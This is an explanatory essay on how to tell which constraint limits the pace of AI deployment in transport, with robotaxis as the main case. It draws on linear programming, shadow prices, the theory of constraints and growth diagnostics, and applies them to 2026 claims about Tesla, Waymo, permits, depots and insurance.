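# What limits the pace of AI deployment in transport, logistics and healthcare, and how to tell

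## What it means for a constraint to bind

In transport, logistics and healthcare, AI works through physical equipment and people. It drives trucks, controls warehouse robots and reads scans for doctors. A company can copy software in seconds, but adding the equipment and people is harder. To run robotaxis, or driverless taxis for paying passengers, a company needs cars, sensors, places to charge and clean the cars, permission, insurance and willing riders. Its growth depends on all of these, and in 2026 observers disagreed about which one was holding it back.

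### Rival answers

Ono, who runs the company Nexgen Japan, identified governance as the binding constraint in *Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI*, an early 2026 opinion piece on the World Economic Forum's website. Once AI moves goods or operates equipment, Ono wrote, "the binding constraint shifts from what systems can do" to how firms assign responsibility and authority. Governance here means arrangements inside a firm more than state regulation: who answers for a robot, which decisions it may make alone, and whether a worker on the floor may stop it.

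In April 2026, Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the limiting factor for the company's robotaxi service, which had just reached Dallas and Houston, was "rigorous validation", the work of making sure the cars are safe before expanding (Alvarez 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). A week later, Axios' *What's next in robotaxis* (2026) identified real estate and electricity as the bottleneck. Brett Hauser, whose company Voltera builds charging sites for driverless fleets, told Axios that a depot needs 4 to 12 megawatts of power, which is hard to find in the middle of a city. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet wrote that the spread of driverless vehicles now depends less on engineering than on regulatory momentum.

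Only one of these answers can be right for a given company in a given city and month. If validation was limiting Tesla in Dallas in April 2026, neither a new depot nor a friendlier regulator would have put more cars on the road there. If depots were the limit, faster validation would not have added any cars.

Some of the disagreement arises because the speakers were talking about different things. On the same April call, Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said battery packs were the biggest limit on the number of cars Tesla could build, and regulators were the limit on its driver-assistance software in the European Union. Neither statement contradicts Musk's, because cars built, software sold in Europe and robotaxis on the road in Texas are different outputs. Axios drew partly on the head of Moove AV, which manages robotaxis for Tesla's main rival, Alphabet's Waymo. "The bottleneck" has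 a definite meaning only for a given output, place and time, and usually a given company.

### One chain with four limits

A constraint binds when loosening it, with everything else unchanged, would speed up deployment now. Take an invented robotaxi operator in one city. Each month it can

- receive 400 vehicles from the factory,
- fit out 250 of them with sensors and computers,
- find new depot space for 300,
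- license 1,000.

A vehicle has to pass all four steps before it carries passengers, so the operator adds only 250 a month, the limit set by fit-out. Fit-out is therefore the constraint that binds. The other three limits have slack, meaning unused room: 150 vehicles in deliveries, 50 in depots and 750 in licences. The city could double the number of licences, or cut it to 250, without changing how many robotaxis the operator adds.

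The operator now builds fit-out capacity for 100 more vehicles, bringing the total to 350. It has depot space for only 300, so it adds 300 vehicles and half of the new capacity stands idle. Depots were the next-in-line constraint, meaning a limit that is slack today but would bind once the present one is relaxed. If the operator then finds depot space for another 200 vehicles, 500 in all, fit-out binds again at 350. Once fit-out capacity passes 400, deliveries become the binding constraint, and licences bind only at 1,000.

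Several of the claims people made in 2026 are about which limit will bind next, sometimes openly so. Yu (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab hits the road*, wrote in September that regulation may become the "next scaling bottleneck" for driverless vehicles. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a Washington think tank's paper on business use of AI in general, is easier to misread as describing a current limit, because it calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States. But CSIS also grants that the blanket policies most businesses hold today generally cover AI. It worries about the next round of renewals, since state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages. So insurance was not yet a binding limit for most businesses when CSIS wrote,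 and whether it becomes the next one depends on how many insurers use those exclusions.

### The chain as a linear programme

A linear programme is a problem of making some quantity as large or as small as possible under limits that are all linear. With $x$ for the number of vehicles added each month, the operator's problem is

$$\max x \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le 400,\;\; x \le 250,\;\; x \le 300,\;\; x \le 1000,\;\; x \ge 0.$$

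The solution is the smallest of the four numbers, $x = 250$. The shadow price of a limit is the gain in output from loosening that limit by one unit. With fit-out capacity $b$ and the other limits as they are, output is $\min(b, 300)$. That rises one for one with $b$ until $b$ reaches 300 and then stops rising, so the shadow price of fit-out is 1 below 300 and 0 above it. Doing the same for each limit in turn gives the whole set:

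| Limit | Capacity per month | Slack | Shadow price | Capacities over which the price holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 400 | 150 | 0 | 250 and above |
| Fit-out | 250 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 300 |
| Depots | 300 | 50 | 0 | 250 and above |
| Licences | 1,000 | 750 | 0 | 250 and above |

The range in the last column matters as much as the price. If ten extra fit-out slots produced ten extra vehicles, projecting the same return on a hundred slots would be wrong by half.

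There is a second way to reach these prices, through what mathematicians call the dual problem. Give each of the four capacities a price, $y_1$ to $y_4$, in units of added vehicles. Every vehicle uses one unit of each capacity, so the prices together must come to at least one vehicle. Then look for the prices that make the operator's whole stock of capacity as cheap as possible:

$$\min\; 400y_1 + 250y_2 + 300y_3 + 1000y_4 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_1+y_2+y_3+y_4 \ge 1,\;\; y_i \ge 0.$$

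The total is smallest, at 250, when the shadow price is $y_2 = 1$ for the scarcest capacity and zero for the others. This minimum equals the number of vehicles added, as it always does when a linear programme has an optimal solution.

Complementary slackness connects the two problems. Under this rule, a limit can have a positive shadow price only if it has no room to spare. If $b_i$ is the capacity of limit $i$, then $y_i(b_i - x) = 0$ for every limit.

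A limit can be full and still be worth nothing to loosen. Suppose depot space, like fit-out, could handle 250 vehicles a month. Both limits would be full, and one more unit of either alone would add no vehicle, while one more of both would add one. The dual problem then has no single answer, because any split of the shadow price between the two limits gives the same minimum. Textbooks on linear programming often call both limits binding because both are full, but by the stricter definition above they bind only as a pair. A regulator who relaxed one rule in a trial and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the rule was harmless, when it was one of two rules that bind together.

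Shadow prices can also be stated in money. If an added robotaxi is worth $10,000 to the operator after all other costs, the operator would pay up to $10,000 for one more fit-out slot and nothing for one more licence. Economists who study national growth also link binding constraints to prices. In its description of growth diagnostics, Growth Lab notes that a binding constraint is usually in short supply and therefore high in price.

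A shadow price of zero in the table means that relaxing a limit slightly would not raise this month's output, but the limit may still need attention now. If a depot takes eighteen months to get its grid connection and a fit-out line takes three, an operator who waits for depots to bind before looking for land will lose more than a year.

This assumes that every vehicle needs each input in fixed proportion. Where one input can partly replace another, several limits can slow an operator at once. For example, an operator short of nearby depot space can park cars at a distant depot and pay for the empty miles. On the April call, Musk described a case where the proportions are fixed. Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, has some 10,000 unique parts, and Musk said that production "will move as fast as the least lucky, slowest, dumbest part", so he declined to forecast the rate. It is easy to tell which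 of four limits is smallest, but with 10,000 new parts the limiting one may change every week.

### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics belongs to operations research, the study of how best to run large organisations with limited means. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out an early version in 1939, after a plywood enterprise asked how to divide work among its machines. His method attached a multiplier to each limit, much like a shadow price. George Dantzig, who worked for the US Air Force, devised the simplex method in 1947, which made large problems of this kind practical to solve.

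Managers mostly know the idea from Eliyahu Goldratt, an Israeli physicist who turned it into a theory of constraints. *The Goal* (1984), which he wrote with Jeff Cox, is a novel about a factory manager who has three months to save a plant and learns to look for the one step that sets the speed of all the others. In the method that grew out of the novel, managers find the constraint, get everything they can out of it before spending money, and hold every other step to its speed. Only then do they pay to enlarge it, after which they look for the constraint again, because it may have moved.

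For the robotaxi operator, holding the other steps to the speed of fit-out means ordering 250 vehicles a month, although the factory could send 400. If it ordered all 400, 150 unfinished cars would pile up every month. The operator might get more out of the constraint by adding a night shift, which could lift fit-out from 250 to 280 with no new building. A linear programme takes the 250 as given, whereas Goldratt advised questioning that figure first. His advice is useful with any claim about a bottleneck, because a reported capacity is often just what people have managed so far.

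### Pace and ceiling

The four limits in the chain are monthly rates, so they set the pace at which deployment grows now. The ceiling is the largest size deployment can reach. Suppose the city has enough riders for 6,000 robotaxis. At 250 a month, the operator reaches that ceiling in 24 months. With 50 more fit-out slots a month, it would take 20. Raising the ceiling to 9,000 would not affect the first 24 months but would then allow another year of growth.

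What newspapers call regulation can limit either the pace of deployment or its maximum scale. A licensing office that can process only so many applications a month limits the pace, while a legal cap on fleet size limits the scale.

Ono writes that firms which treat governance as an afterthought "may see early gains" but will then find that scale amplifies fragility. If Ono is right, a firm with poor governance can grow quickly at first, but poor governance limits how large it can safely grow. Ono supports this with general reasoning about physical accidents, which a software update can't undo, and describes no firm that grew faster because it governed better.

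Jeff Farrah, who heads the trade association for driverless vehicles, told a US Senate committee in February that the lack of a federal policy framework handicaps American companies (Farrah 2026, *Hit the Road, Mac*). He also said that the pace of deployment in the US has steadily increased. Both statements can be true, because a binding constraint slows growth but need not stop it. The operator above is held back and still adds 250 vehicles every month. But steady growth without a federal framework is not evidence that the lack of one is the binding constraint. Farrah would have to show that companies would have grown faster with a framework in places where state law already let them operate.

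### Two cities, one total

The example can be extended to a second city, where the operator has a separate fit-out shop that can equip 150 vehicles a month. Depots and deliveries are ample, but the law forbids cars without drivers, so the operator adds no vehicles there and the national total stays at 250.

Two constraints now bind on that total of 250. Fifty more fit-out slots in the open city would raise it to 300, and a change of law in the closed city would raise it to 400. Someone who said that fit-out holds the country back would be right, and so would someone who said that the law does. The total alone does not show that the cause differs between the two cities.

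If instead a single shop with 250 slots serves both cities, changing the law in the closed city adds nothing to the national total, because every car that goes there is one fewer for the open city. The law still binds for the people of the closed city, who would get their first robotaxis if it changed, but it does not bind for the country until the open city reaches its ceiling of 6,000. Whether a local ban slows national deployment therefore depends on what the cities share and on how close the open ones are to their ceilings.

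Real companies face this kind of mixture. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), Tekedra Mawakana set out plans for testing and new services in 20 cities over the year. In some cities, Waymo can go from mapping to paid rides within months. Others take much longer, especially where the city or state has no rules on robotaxis. Waymo's weekly trip count combines both kinds of city.

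Tesla's case was less clear. In January 2026 the company planned to be in seven metropolitan areas by the end of June, but the Reuters report that CTV News carried in July found that it had met the date in only three. On that month's earnings call, Lars Moravy, the head of vehicle engineering, said that rules differ from city to city and that Tesla was meeting them one at a time. Taneja said the company wanted to sort out kinks in software and operations in a small fleet. The fleet still numbered in the dozens, and when an analyst asked what was stopping Tesla from adding more vehicles, Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, replied that a few vehicles can cover a lot of miles. Moravy's explanation could account for the lack of service in Phoenix and Las Vegas, which were on the January list. It does much less to explain Dallas, where the service was already open but Reuters reporters found long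 waits and sometimes no car at all.

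## How to tell a binding constraint from the next one in line

The robotaxi operator could find its binding constraint by comparing four numbers. Outsiders don't have those numbers for Tesla in Dallas, only a rough count of the cars running, a few prices, and what people with a stake in the company tell them. Development economists have worked on a similar problem for two decades. A poor country usually has bad roads, weak courts, too few engineers and expensive credit at once, and its government can fix only one or two of them at a time.

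### Ranking distortions by what they cost

In the 1990s, many governments adopted similar market reforms, but only some of their economies grew quickly. In response, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, advised governments to look for the constraint that reduces growth the most instead of working through long lists of reforms.

In their model, many activities in an economy are distorted. A distortion is a gap between what a little more of an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who would carry it out. A tax on investment opens such a gap, because the investor keeps only part of the return. Let $\tau_j$ be the size of the gap in activity $j$, and $u$ the welfare of the average member of society. A small increase in $\tau_j$ then changes welfare at the rate

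$$\frac{du}{d\tau_j} = -\lambda_j + \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{\partial\left[\mu_i^s(\tau,\dots) - \mu_i^p(\tau,\dots)\right]}{\partial \tau_j}.$$

Here $\mu_i^s$ and $\mu_i^p$ are the values to society and to private individuals of a little more of activity $i$. Each multiplier $\lambda_i$ is zero or positive and works like the shadow price of a fit-out slot. It is the gain from shrinking distortion $i$ by one unit, ignoring any effect on other activities. The equation gives the effect of increasing a distortion, so the gain from reducing one has the opposite sign.

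The sum adds up the side effects of changing one distortion, which are the shifts in other activities' gaps, each weighted by that activity's multiplier. If activity $j$ is the only distorted one, there are no side effects and easing its distortion is a clear gain. If other distortions remain, the side effects can increase the gain, reduce it or turn it into a loss.

Hausmann and colleagues give the example of a country that taxes imports of a finished good and of a part used to make it. The tariff on the finished good already lets its makers earn more from it than it is worth to the country, so they make too much of it. Cutting the tariff on the part widens this gap by making the finished good more profitable still. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the multiplier is 3 for the part and 5 for the finished good, and that each unit cut from the part's tariff widens the finished good's gap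 by 0.8. The direct gain is 3 and the side effect is a loss of $5 \times 0.8 = 4$, so the country is worse off by 1. Their other example is a government that lifts its limits on foreign borrowing while households and firms already give too little weight to the future.

The same thing could happen with robotaxis in a city that caps their number and lets every car use crowded streets for free. Lifting the cap would give riders more trips, but it would also add cars that pay nothing for the delay they cause. If free use of crowded streets does more harm than the cap, residents may be worse off overall. The number of robotaxis would still rise, so the cap is a binding constraint on deployment, whether or not the city should lift it.

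Removing every distortion at once would avoid the problem, but no government can do that or even list them all, and economists usually cannot work out the side effects in advance. Shrinking the widest gaps first may achieve little, because a wide gap is not always an important one. A country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily can gain almost nothing from dropping the tax if its firms have nothing worth borrowing for. Similarly, a permit procedure that runs to hundreds of pages can have a shadow price of zero if the permits still arrive before the vehicles do.

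Hausmann and colleagues rank distortions by their multipliers, reasoning that side effects are less likely to cancel a direct gain when that gain is large. The equation does not guarantee this rule of thumb, because a second distortion with a large multiplier also makes the side effects large.

### Five signs of a binding constraint

Nobody can observe a multiplier directly. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) turned the idea into a working method. Economists who use it look for four signs, and factory managers would add a fifth.

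A binding constraint should have a high shadow price, meaning that people would pay a lot for a little more of whatever is scarce. Around 2000, Brazil and El Salvador both had low savings and poorly schooled workers, so looking only at quantities would have led to the same diagnosis for both. But Brazil's overnight interest rate in 1998 was more than 30 percent after inflation, while El Salvador's banks had some of the lowest lending rates in Latin America and so much spare money that they lent it to firms in neighbouring countries. Returns to education were among the highest in the region in Brazil and below the regional average in El Salvador. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco concluded from this that a lack of savings held Brazil back, while a shortage of investments worth making held El Salvador back.

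Several limits can have high shadow prices at once when inputs can partly replace one another, so a high shadow price alone does not show which limit matters most. McCulloch and Zileviciute (2017), in *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?*, call it a necessary but not sufficient condition for a binding constraint. They also warn against inferring it from the price users pay. Many governments hold electricity tariffs below cost, so power can be cheap but hard to get.

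Relaxing a binding constraint should raise output. Remittances gave El Salvador more to invest, but domestic saving fell by almost as much and total investment hardly changed. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, compare Ghana, where schooling expanded greatly and income per head stagnated, with Thailand, where schooling grew more slowly and income boomed. Lack of schooling was therefore unlikely to be what held Ghana back in those decades. The Thai case is harder to interpret because Japanese firms were building factories there in the same years.

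Evidence for this sign is often weaker than it looks. McCulloch and Zileviciute found estimates that unreliable power cost Ghana at least 5.6 percent of its national income and Benin 6.5 percent of its output. These figures estimate the damage, but a firm with perfectly reliable power might have run into another shortage before it recovered the whole loss.

**Costly bypass.** Firms that feel a limit spend money to get around it. In Uganda, power from a private generator cost two to six times as much as grid power, and in Nigeria about 60 percent of businesses owned a generator. But McCulloch and Zileviciute cite research on Africa which found that generators would remain common even if the grid never failed, partly because firms want a back-up for emergencies. Paying to run a generator all day is therefore better evidence of a binding constraint than owning one.

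If a factor is scarce, the businesses that need least of it should do best and those that need most should be rare, just as a desert has camels, which need little water, but no hippos. The World Bank reported that industries which depend on electricity did not open in Uganda. In Benin, growth came from farming, trade and transport while industry stalled. McCulloch and Zileviciute say that none of the studies they reviewed ruled out other reasons for such patterns.

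Work piles up at a binding constraint. In a factory, for example, unfinished goods collect in front of the slowest machine, and the machines after it stand idle part of the time. A well-run operator hides this sign by ordering only what its slowest step can handle, so it is better to ask which supplier it has told to slow down.

The table shows what an observer would look for if the suspected limit were a permit, a sensor or an insurance policy.

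| Sign | Permit | Sensor | Insurance policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High shadow price | Firms pay far more than the fee to get one sooner, or buy a company that already holds one | Buyers pay above list price for early delivery | Premiums run well above the claims an insurer could expect |
| Output moves | Vehicles appear soon after approvals and stop when approvals stop | Fleet growth follows sensor deliveries month by month | Vehicles stand idle when an insurer withdraws and return with a new one |
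| Costly bypass | The firm keeps a human driver its software does not need, or launches in a worse market | The firm redesigns the vehicle around a poorer sensor or makes its own | The firm sets aside its own money to pay claims |
| Camels and hippos | Machines spread in private yards and warehouses that need no permit | Designs with few sensors spread fastest | Firms rich enough to bear their own losses grow, and small ones do not |
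| Work piles up | Finished vehicles wait for approval | Vehicles without sensors fill the workshop | Approved vehicles with signed customers wait for cover |

The entries for permits and insurance are the hardest to use. A permit has a fee but no market price, so an observer has to add up the costs of lawyers, delay and waiting staff. A high insurance premium may reflect a dangerous vehicle, in which case the limit is reliability and the insurer is passing on the cost of expected claims. Comparing the premium with the firm's actual claims helps, but a firm with a few dozen vehicles has too few claims for a reliable comparison.

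A human driver in the cab is the most ambiguous sign, because a driver gets round a missing permit, an insurer's refusal and unreliable software all at once. That the firm is paying for a driver shows that some constraint binds, but not which one. To narrow it down, an observer would have to find a place where the law and the insurer both allow an empty cab. If the firm keeps a driver there too, permits and insurance are not the reason.

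### Loosening two limits separately and together

Several of these signs can appear before a limit binds. An operator that expects to run out of depot space may already be paying high rents for land. The surest way to tell the binding limit from the next one is to loosen each separately, then both together.

The operator starts at 250 vehicles a month, limited by fit-out, and its depots have room for 300. Adding 100 depot spaces leaves it at 250. Adding 100 fit-out slots instead raises it to 300, the limit set by its depots, and adding both raises it to 350. More depot space therefore adds nothing on its own but adds 50 vehicles a month once the fit-out slots are in place.

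Expanding the depots alone fails the test because the fit-out shop sends them only 250 vehicles, which they already have room for. After the fit-out shop expands, it sends them 350, more than they can hold, and the same 100 extra spaces become useful.

Testing limits together also separates a next-in-line constraint from a slack one. Adding licences has no effect, either alone or after fit-out has grown by 100. The combinations below use the chain and the two-city example, with gains measured in vehicles a month over the starting 250.

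| Limits A and B | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit-out binds, depots come next | +50 | 0 | +100 |
| Fit-out binds, licences have ample slack | +50 | 0 | +50 |
| Fit-out and depots both stand at 250, and each rises by 50 | 0 | 0 | +50 |
| Fit-out (50 more slots) binds in the open city, the law in the closed one | +50 | +150 | +200 |

Statisticians would call the difference between the joint gain and the two separate gains an interaction. With $Y_0$ for output at the start, $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ for output after each change alone, and $Y_{AB}$ for output after both,

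$$I = Y_{AB} - Y_A - Y_B + Y_0.$$

The interaction for fit-out and depots is $350 - 300 - 250 + 250 = 50$. It is zero for fit-out and licences, and also for the two cities, where each change works without the other. The interaction is also 50 when two limits bind as a pair, so it has to be read alongside the result of each change on its own.

The changes have to be big enough. If the operator added only 50 fit-out slots, it would reach 300 with or without new depots, so the depots would look as slack as the licences. The changes also need time to work. If a grid connection takes eighteen months, a six-month trial could not show any benefit from spending on depots.

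No one can observe the same city in all four cases at once, but different places sometimes supply them. Suppose several states drop a permit rule, and operators have finished vehicles ready in some of those states but none in the others. If permits are the binding constraint where vehicles are ready and the next in line elsewhere, deployment should jump in the first group and stay flat in the second until vehicles arrive. States that kept the rule, with and without spare vehicles, supply the other two cases. Averaging over all the states that dropped the rule would mix a large effect with none and make the effect look modest.

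The order of constraints can also show up over time. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis interrupted its growth in 2002. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco argue that growth had raised the shadow price of the country's weak institutions, which mattered less while the economy was small. Gelb, Ramachandran and colleagues found a similar pattern across countries in *What matters to African firms?*. Firms in the poorest countries complained most about power, finance and being unable to plan ahead, and as those problems eased, governance moved up the list of complaints. This is consistent with the next constraint starting to bind, though richer countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

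### Reverse causation

Rules and technology can advance together because the technology prompts the rules. Legislators have little reason to write a law for driverless vehicles until a company wants to run some, and a state that already hosts test fleets is more likely to pass one. The number of laws would then closely track the number of vehicles even if the laws had not sped up deployment.

The same difficulty arises with electricity. McCulloch and Zileviciute note that growth raises demand for power and so worsens shortages, which makes it unclear whether a shortage slows growth or results from it. Tanzania grew by more than 7 percent a year for several years although only 24 percent of its people had electricity. A shortage can both result from growth and slow it, since rapid growth may use up the spare power and then be held back by the shortage.

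If states loosened their rules years before any company had a vehicle ready, and nothing happened, the rules were not binding then. They may have been next in line, so this is weak evidence of what the same rules would do today. Rule changes made for reasons unrelated to the technology, such as a court decision about another industry, are better evidence. Changes that a company lobbied for in its favourite market are the worst evidence, because the company probably chose a place where it was about to expand anyway.

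### Anticipation

Firms also act on limits they expect. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco describe investors who see a government heading for a default or a devaluation and protect their money long before either happens, so investment is low even while the current rules look acceptable.

Now suppose the robotaxi operator expects the city to cap its fleet soon, so it builds only 250 fit-out slots. An observer finds the fit-out shop full and 750 licences unused. By the definition used so far, fit-out is the binding constraint, because an extra slot would add a vehicle. But the operator kept the shop small because it expected the cap, so a promise from the city not to impose one could do more for deployment than a subsidy for fit-out equipment.

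When a firm has reached a limit that it could cheaply raise but doesn't, another constraint may be close behind. Suppose an operator's fit-out slots are all in use, an extra vehicle is worth $10,000 to it, and an extra slot costs $4,000 per vehicle. The operator should be adding slots. If it isn't, either the figures are wrong or it expects something else to stop it before the investment pays off.

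Before-and-after comparisons also mislead when firms act before a law passes. A company that is confident a bill will pass in June may start hiring and ordering in January. Anyone who compares growth before and after June will then find little change and conclude that the law did not matter. The comparison has to split the data at the date when firms first expected the law, which is harder to find than the date of the vote.

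### What firms complain about

The simplest way to find out what holds a firm back is to ask its managers. In the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys, managers choose their biggest obstacle from a list of fifteen. By the mid-2010s, the surveys had covered more than 130,000 companies in 135 economies. McCulloch and Zileviciute compared these answers with 55 country diagnoses. They chose the 55 from 152 candidates because these diagnoses properly applied the method of Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco to a whole country.

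The diagnoses and the firm surveys agreed on electricity. It was a binding constraint in 40 percent of the diagnoses, and it was firms' most common complaint in South Asia and their second most common in sub-Saharan Africa. The two sources disagreed sharply on finance. More than a quarter of firms in sub-Saharan Africa called access to finance their biggest obstacle, almost twice the share that chose electricity, but only 12 of the 55 diagnoses found that costly finance was a binding constraint, and only two of those were for African countries. *The binding constraint on firms' growth in developing countries*, which uses the same surveys, ranks finance among the most binding constraints everywhere, with other obstacles far behind.

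McCulloch and Zileviciute suggest that firms complain when a bank refuses them money for a bad project as well as for a good one. That seems likely. A company whose vehicle is not safe enough will likewise experience the regulator's refusal as a regulatory problem. The diagnoses are an imperfect benchmark too, since each depends partly on an analyst's judgement, but the analyst at least checks whether anything else in the economy behaves as if finance were scarce.

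Surveys also leave out firms that a constraint kept from opening. An entrepreneur who never opened a factory because the power was unreliable is not surveyed, so the answers of existing firms understate how much electricity matters. Similarly, the operators running robotaxis in 2026 had all found insurance, so asking them whether insurance was a problem would miss any firm that failed to get it.

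Managers' mood can also affect how serious they say a constraint is. Clarke (2011), in *Are Managers' Perceptions of Constraints to Growth Reliable?*, used a power crisis that struck South Africa while the World Bank was surveying managers there in 2007 and 2008. The share who called electricity a serious constraint rose from 11 to 49 percent. Complaints about tax, finance and regulation also rose, but their ranking relative to one another stayed the same. So a rise in complaints about regulators after a bad year for an industry is weak evidence that regulators have become a bigger obstacle, while a complaint that rises above all the others deserves more attention.

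Firms' complaints can mislead a government even when they are honest and accurate. *Using surveys of business perceptions as a guide to growth-enhancing fiscal reforms* (2014) makes this point using growth models in which an income tax pays for public services that firms use. If a firm gets the tax cut it asks for, it may lose a road it needs. Similarly, a firm that wants a lighter safety review may undervalue the public confidence that the review creates.

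People who speak for an industry have interests too. Hauser, who told Axios that power for depots was scarce, sells depots with power. Farrah, who asked the Senate for a federal framework, represents the companies it would govern. Either could still be right, and someone who sells a scarce thing may well be the first to notice the shortage. But their statements are stronger evidence when they come with a price, a waiting time or an expensive workaround that others can check.

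### Criticism of growth diagnostics

Mercer-Blackman wrote in *Constraints to growth* that the method seldom produces priorities, because analysts can show that almost any issue is a major constraint in some context. The 55 diagnoses support this. Seventy-eight percent of them included risks such as corruption, insecure property or bad taxes, 56 percent included poor infrastructure, and many included several constraints at once. A country can have more than one, as the two-city example showed, but a method meant to find the one or two that matter most should not so often produce a longer list.

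McCulloch and Zileviciute report similar doubts from other economists. Felipe and Usui objected that price signals are hard to identify and that the branches of the diagnosis are not independent. Habermann and Padrutt thought the method was so flexible that the result could depend on how the analyst applied it. The review gives some support to this view, since none of the 55 diagnoses put poor geography among the most binding constraints, although the countries included Afghanistan, Nepal and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Analysts probably left geography out because they were looking for things a government could change. Similarly, an adviser to a transport ministry is likely to find that rules hold back driverless vehicles, while an adviser to a sensor maker may never examine the rules.

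The scale also differs, because Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco wrote about whole countries. *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) treats the search for economy-wide constraints as only one of three kinds of diagnostics. A country has thousands of firms to compare by how much they depend on whatever is scarce, but a city may have two robotaxi operators, and one bad software release at either would hide any pattern.

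After more than a decade of diagnoses, Cheston, Cunningham, Hausmann and colleagues report in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth* that a finance constraint is often harder to disprove than to prove. Almost every project needs money, so a lack of money can explain almost every project that failed. Lenders also know less than borrowers in every financial system, so an analyst who looks for signs of trouble will always find some. A government that wrongly blames finance may regulate banks so heavily that it damages the trust lending depends on.

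Each sign that a constraint is binding needs sound evidence. In El Salvador, interest rates were low and investment was flat, which suggests that finance was not the binding constraint there.

Validation, public trust and good governance are as hard to rule out as finance. Any slow rollout fits the claim that the cars needed more validation, since a car can always be safer. Musk's claim about Tesla can be tested only if it comes with a prediction. If validation was the limit in Dallas, the fleet should grow within a few months of a software version that Tesla considers safe enough to expand with, even if Tesla adds no depots, permits or new insurer. If the fleet then stays at a few dozen cars, validation was at most one of the limits, and the next step is to look at what Tesla is spending money to get around.

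## The view that rules and permits bind

The claim that rules hold back driverless vehicles is easier to test than most competing explanations because permits are public, whereas outsiders see little of a company's validation work. Agencies publish the dates on which a company applied and they answered, and anyone can see what the company did next.

### The case for a national rulebook

In the United States, the federal government sets vehicle safety standards, states license drivers and local governments regulate road use. Self-driving cars involve all three levels of government. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* describes the result as a free-for-all, because Congress had passed no law settling who decides what. Bills on driverless vehicles had failed in seven states, including Illinois, Virginia and Washington, and cities such as Minneapolis and Portland were drafting their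 own ordinances.

Some of these rules would stop one company and leave another alone. A New Jersey bill would shut out Tesla, whose cars rely only on cameras, by requiring cameras and at least two additional sensors. Other rules would limit every operator. Washington, D.C., where Waymo has announced plans for a service, was considering a bill to cap the number of robotaxis and charge operators 15 cents per mile, to discourage them from letting empty cars circle. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article by Smith and Wansley, cites data showing that Waymo's cars in San Francisco drive more than 40 percent of their miles without a passenger. At that rate, the D.C. charge would be at least 25 cents for each mile with a passenger. The local Teamsters union opposed even this bill because its members' driving jobs were at stake.

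Supporters of lighter rules worry most about rules set by individual cities, because a large metropolitan area contains many cities and a taxi crosses their boundaries all day. *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a failed 2024 bill to let Californian cities regulate robotaxis individually could have seriously hampered the industry.

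Even a fairly quick permit can cause a long delay if a company waits for it before starting other work. If a permit takes nine months and a depot takes twelve, a company that starts both at once opens after twelve months, and the permit adds no delay. A company that won't sign a lease until it has the permit opens after twenty-one months, even though the permit is the shorter step. The delay comes from uncertainty about whether the city will grant the permit, and a national rulebook would remove some of that uncertainty.

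The companies don't all want the same rules, though. According to Axios, Uber is pushing for laws that would require networks to mix robotaxis with human drivers, partly to keep Waymo from getting too far ahead.

### The federal limit on cars without controls

Federal safety standards were written for cars with steering wheels and pedals. A manufacturer that leaves them out may need an exemption, and the law limits exemptions either by purpose or by number of vehicles. For years, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was slow to consider requests. In 2025 it promised faster reviews and soon granted an exemption to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, whose vehicle can drive in either direction and seats passengers facing each other.

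This federal limit can bind Zoox without binding Waymo. Smith and Wansley explain that a company needs no exemption if it adds its driving system to a car that already meets the standards. Waymo does this by modifying ordinary cars from other manufacturers, which keep their steering wheels. The workaround is fairly cheap, and Waymo became the largest American operator while using it. The limit therefore explains little about the size of the American fleet so far. It may matter more as companies move to vehicles designed without a driver's seat, but NHTSA can change the standards without Congress, and the Trump administration has begun rewriting them.

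### Where driverless service started

If permits bind, companies should crowd into permissive states and fill the room they have there. The early history does not fit this well.

| State | Year the state opened the way | First driverless service for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2017 | 2022, Austin |
| Arizona | 2018 | 2020, Phoenix |
| Florida | 2019 | 2026, Miami |
| California | 2020 (rules for paid service) | 2022, San Francisco |

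Texas and Florida waited five years or more for robotaxi service after their laws allowed cars with no one at the wheel, even though Texas had also barred its cities from adding rules. California has some of the most demanding rules in the country, including separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment. In Arizona, a company mainly has to give the police a plan for dealing with its vehicles and acknowledge in writing that it meets certain requirements. Yet despite California's rules, Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, was deploying a fleet in San Francisco in 2022, years before anyone did so in Miami.

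So for most of that period, the laws of Texas and Florida allowed more driverless cars than companies were running, because no company had enough cars it trusted to drive alone there.

By September 2026, the pattern had moved towards what the view predicts. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) announced launches that brought its total to 14 cities. Eight of them are in Texas (four), Florida (three) and Arizona (one), which together hold fewer than one in five Americans. But these states also have little snow, and the approval that California gave Waymo in 2026 covers rain, fog and hail but not widespread snow and ice. They also have large, spread-out cities where people travel mostly by car. A company that didn't consider the law when choosing cities might have picked many of the same ones.

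For its first seven and a half months in San Antonio, Waymo also expanded more slowly than the rules allowed, so something other than permission set its pace. Texas sets no cap on fleet size, but when Waymo opened in the city in February 2026, it had "dozens" of cars on about 60 square miles and kept them off highways, according to Axios' *Waymo launches driverless car service in San Antonio* (2026). Waymo did not open the service to everyone until 14 October, according to its company blog, *From the road* (2026).

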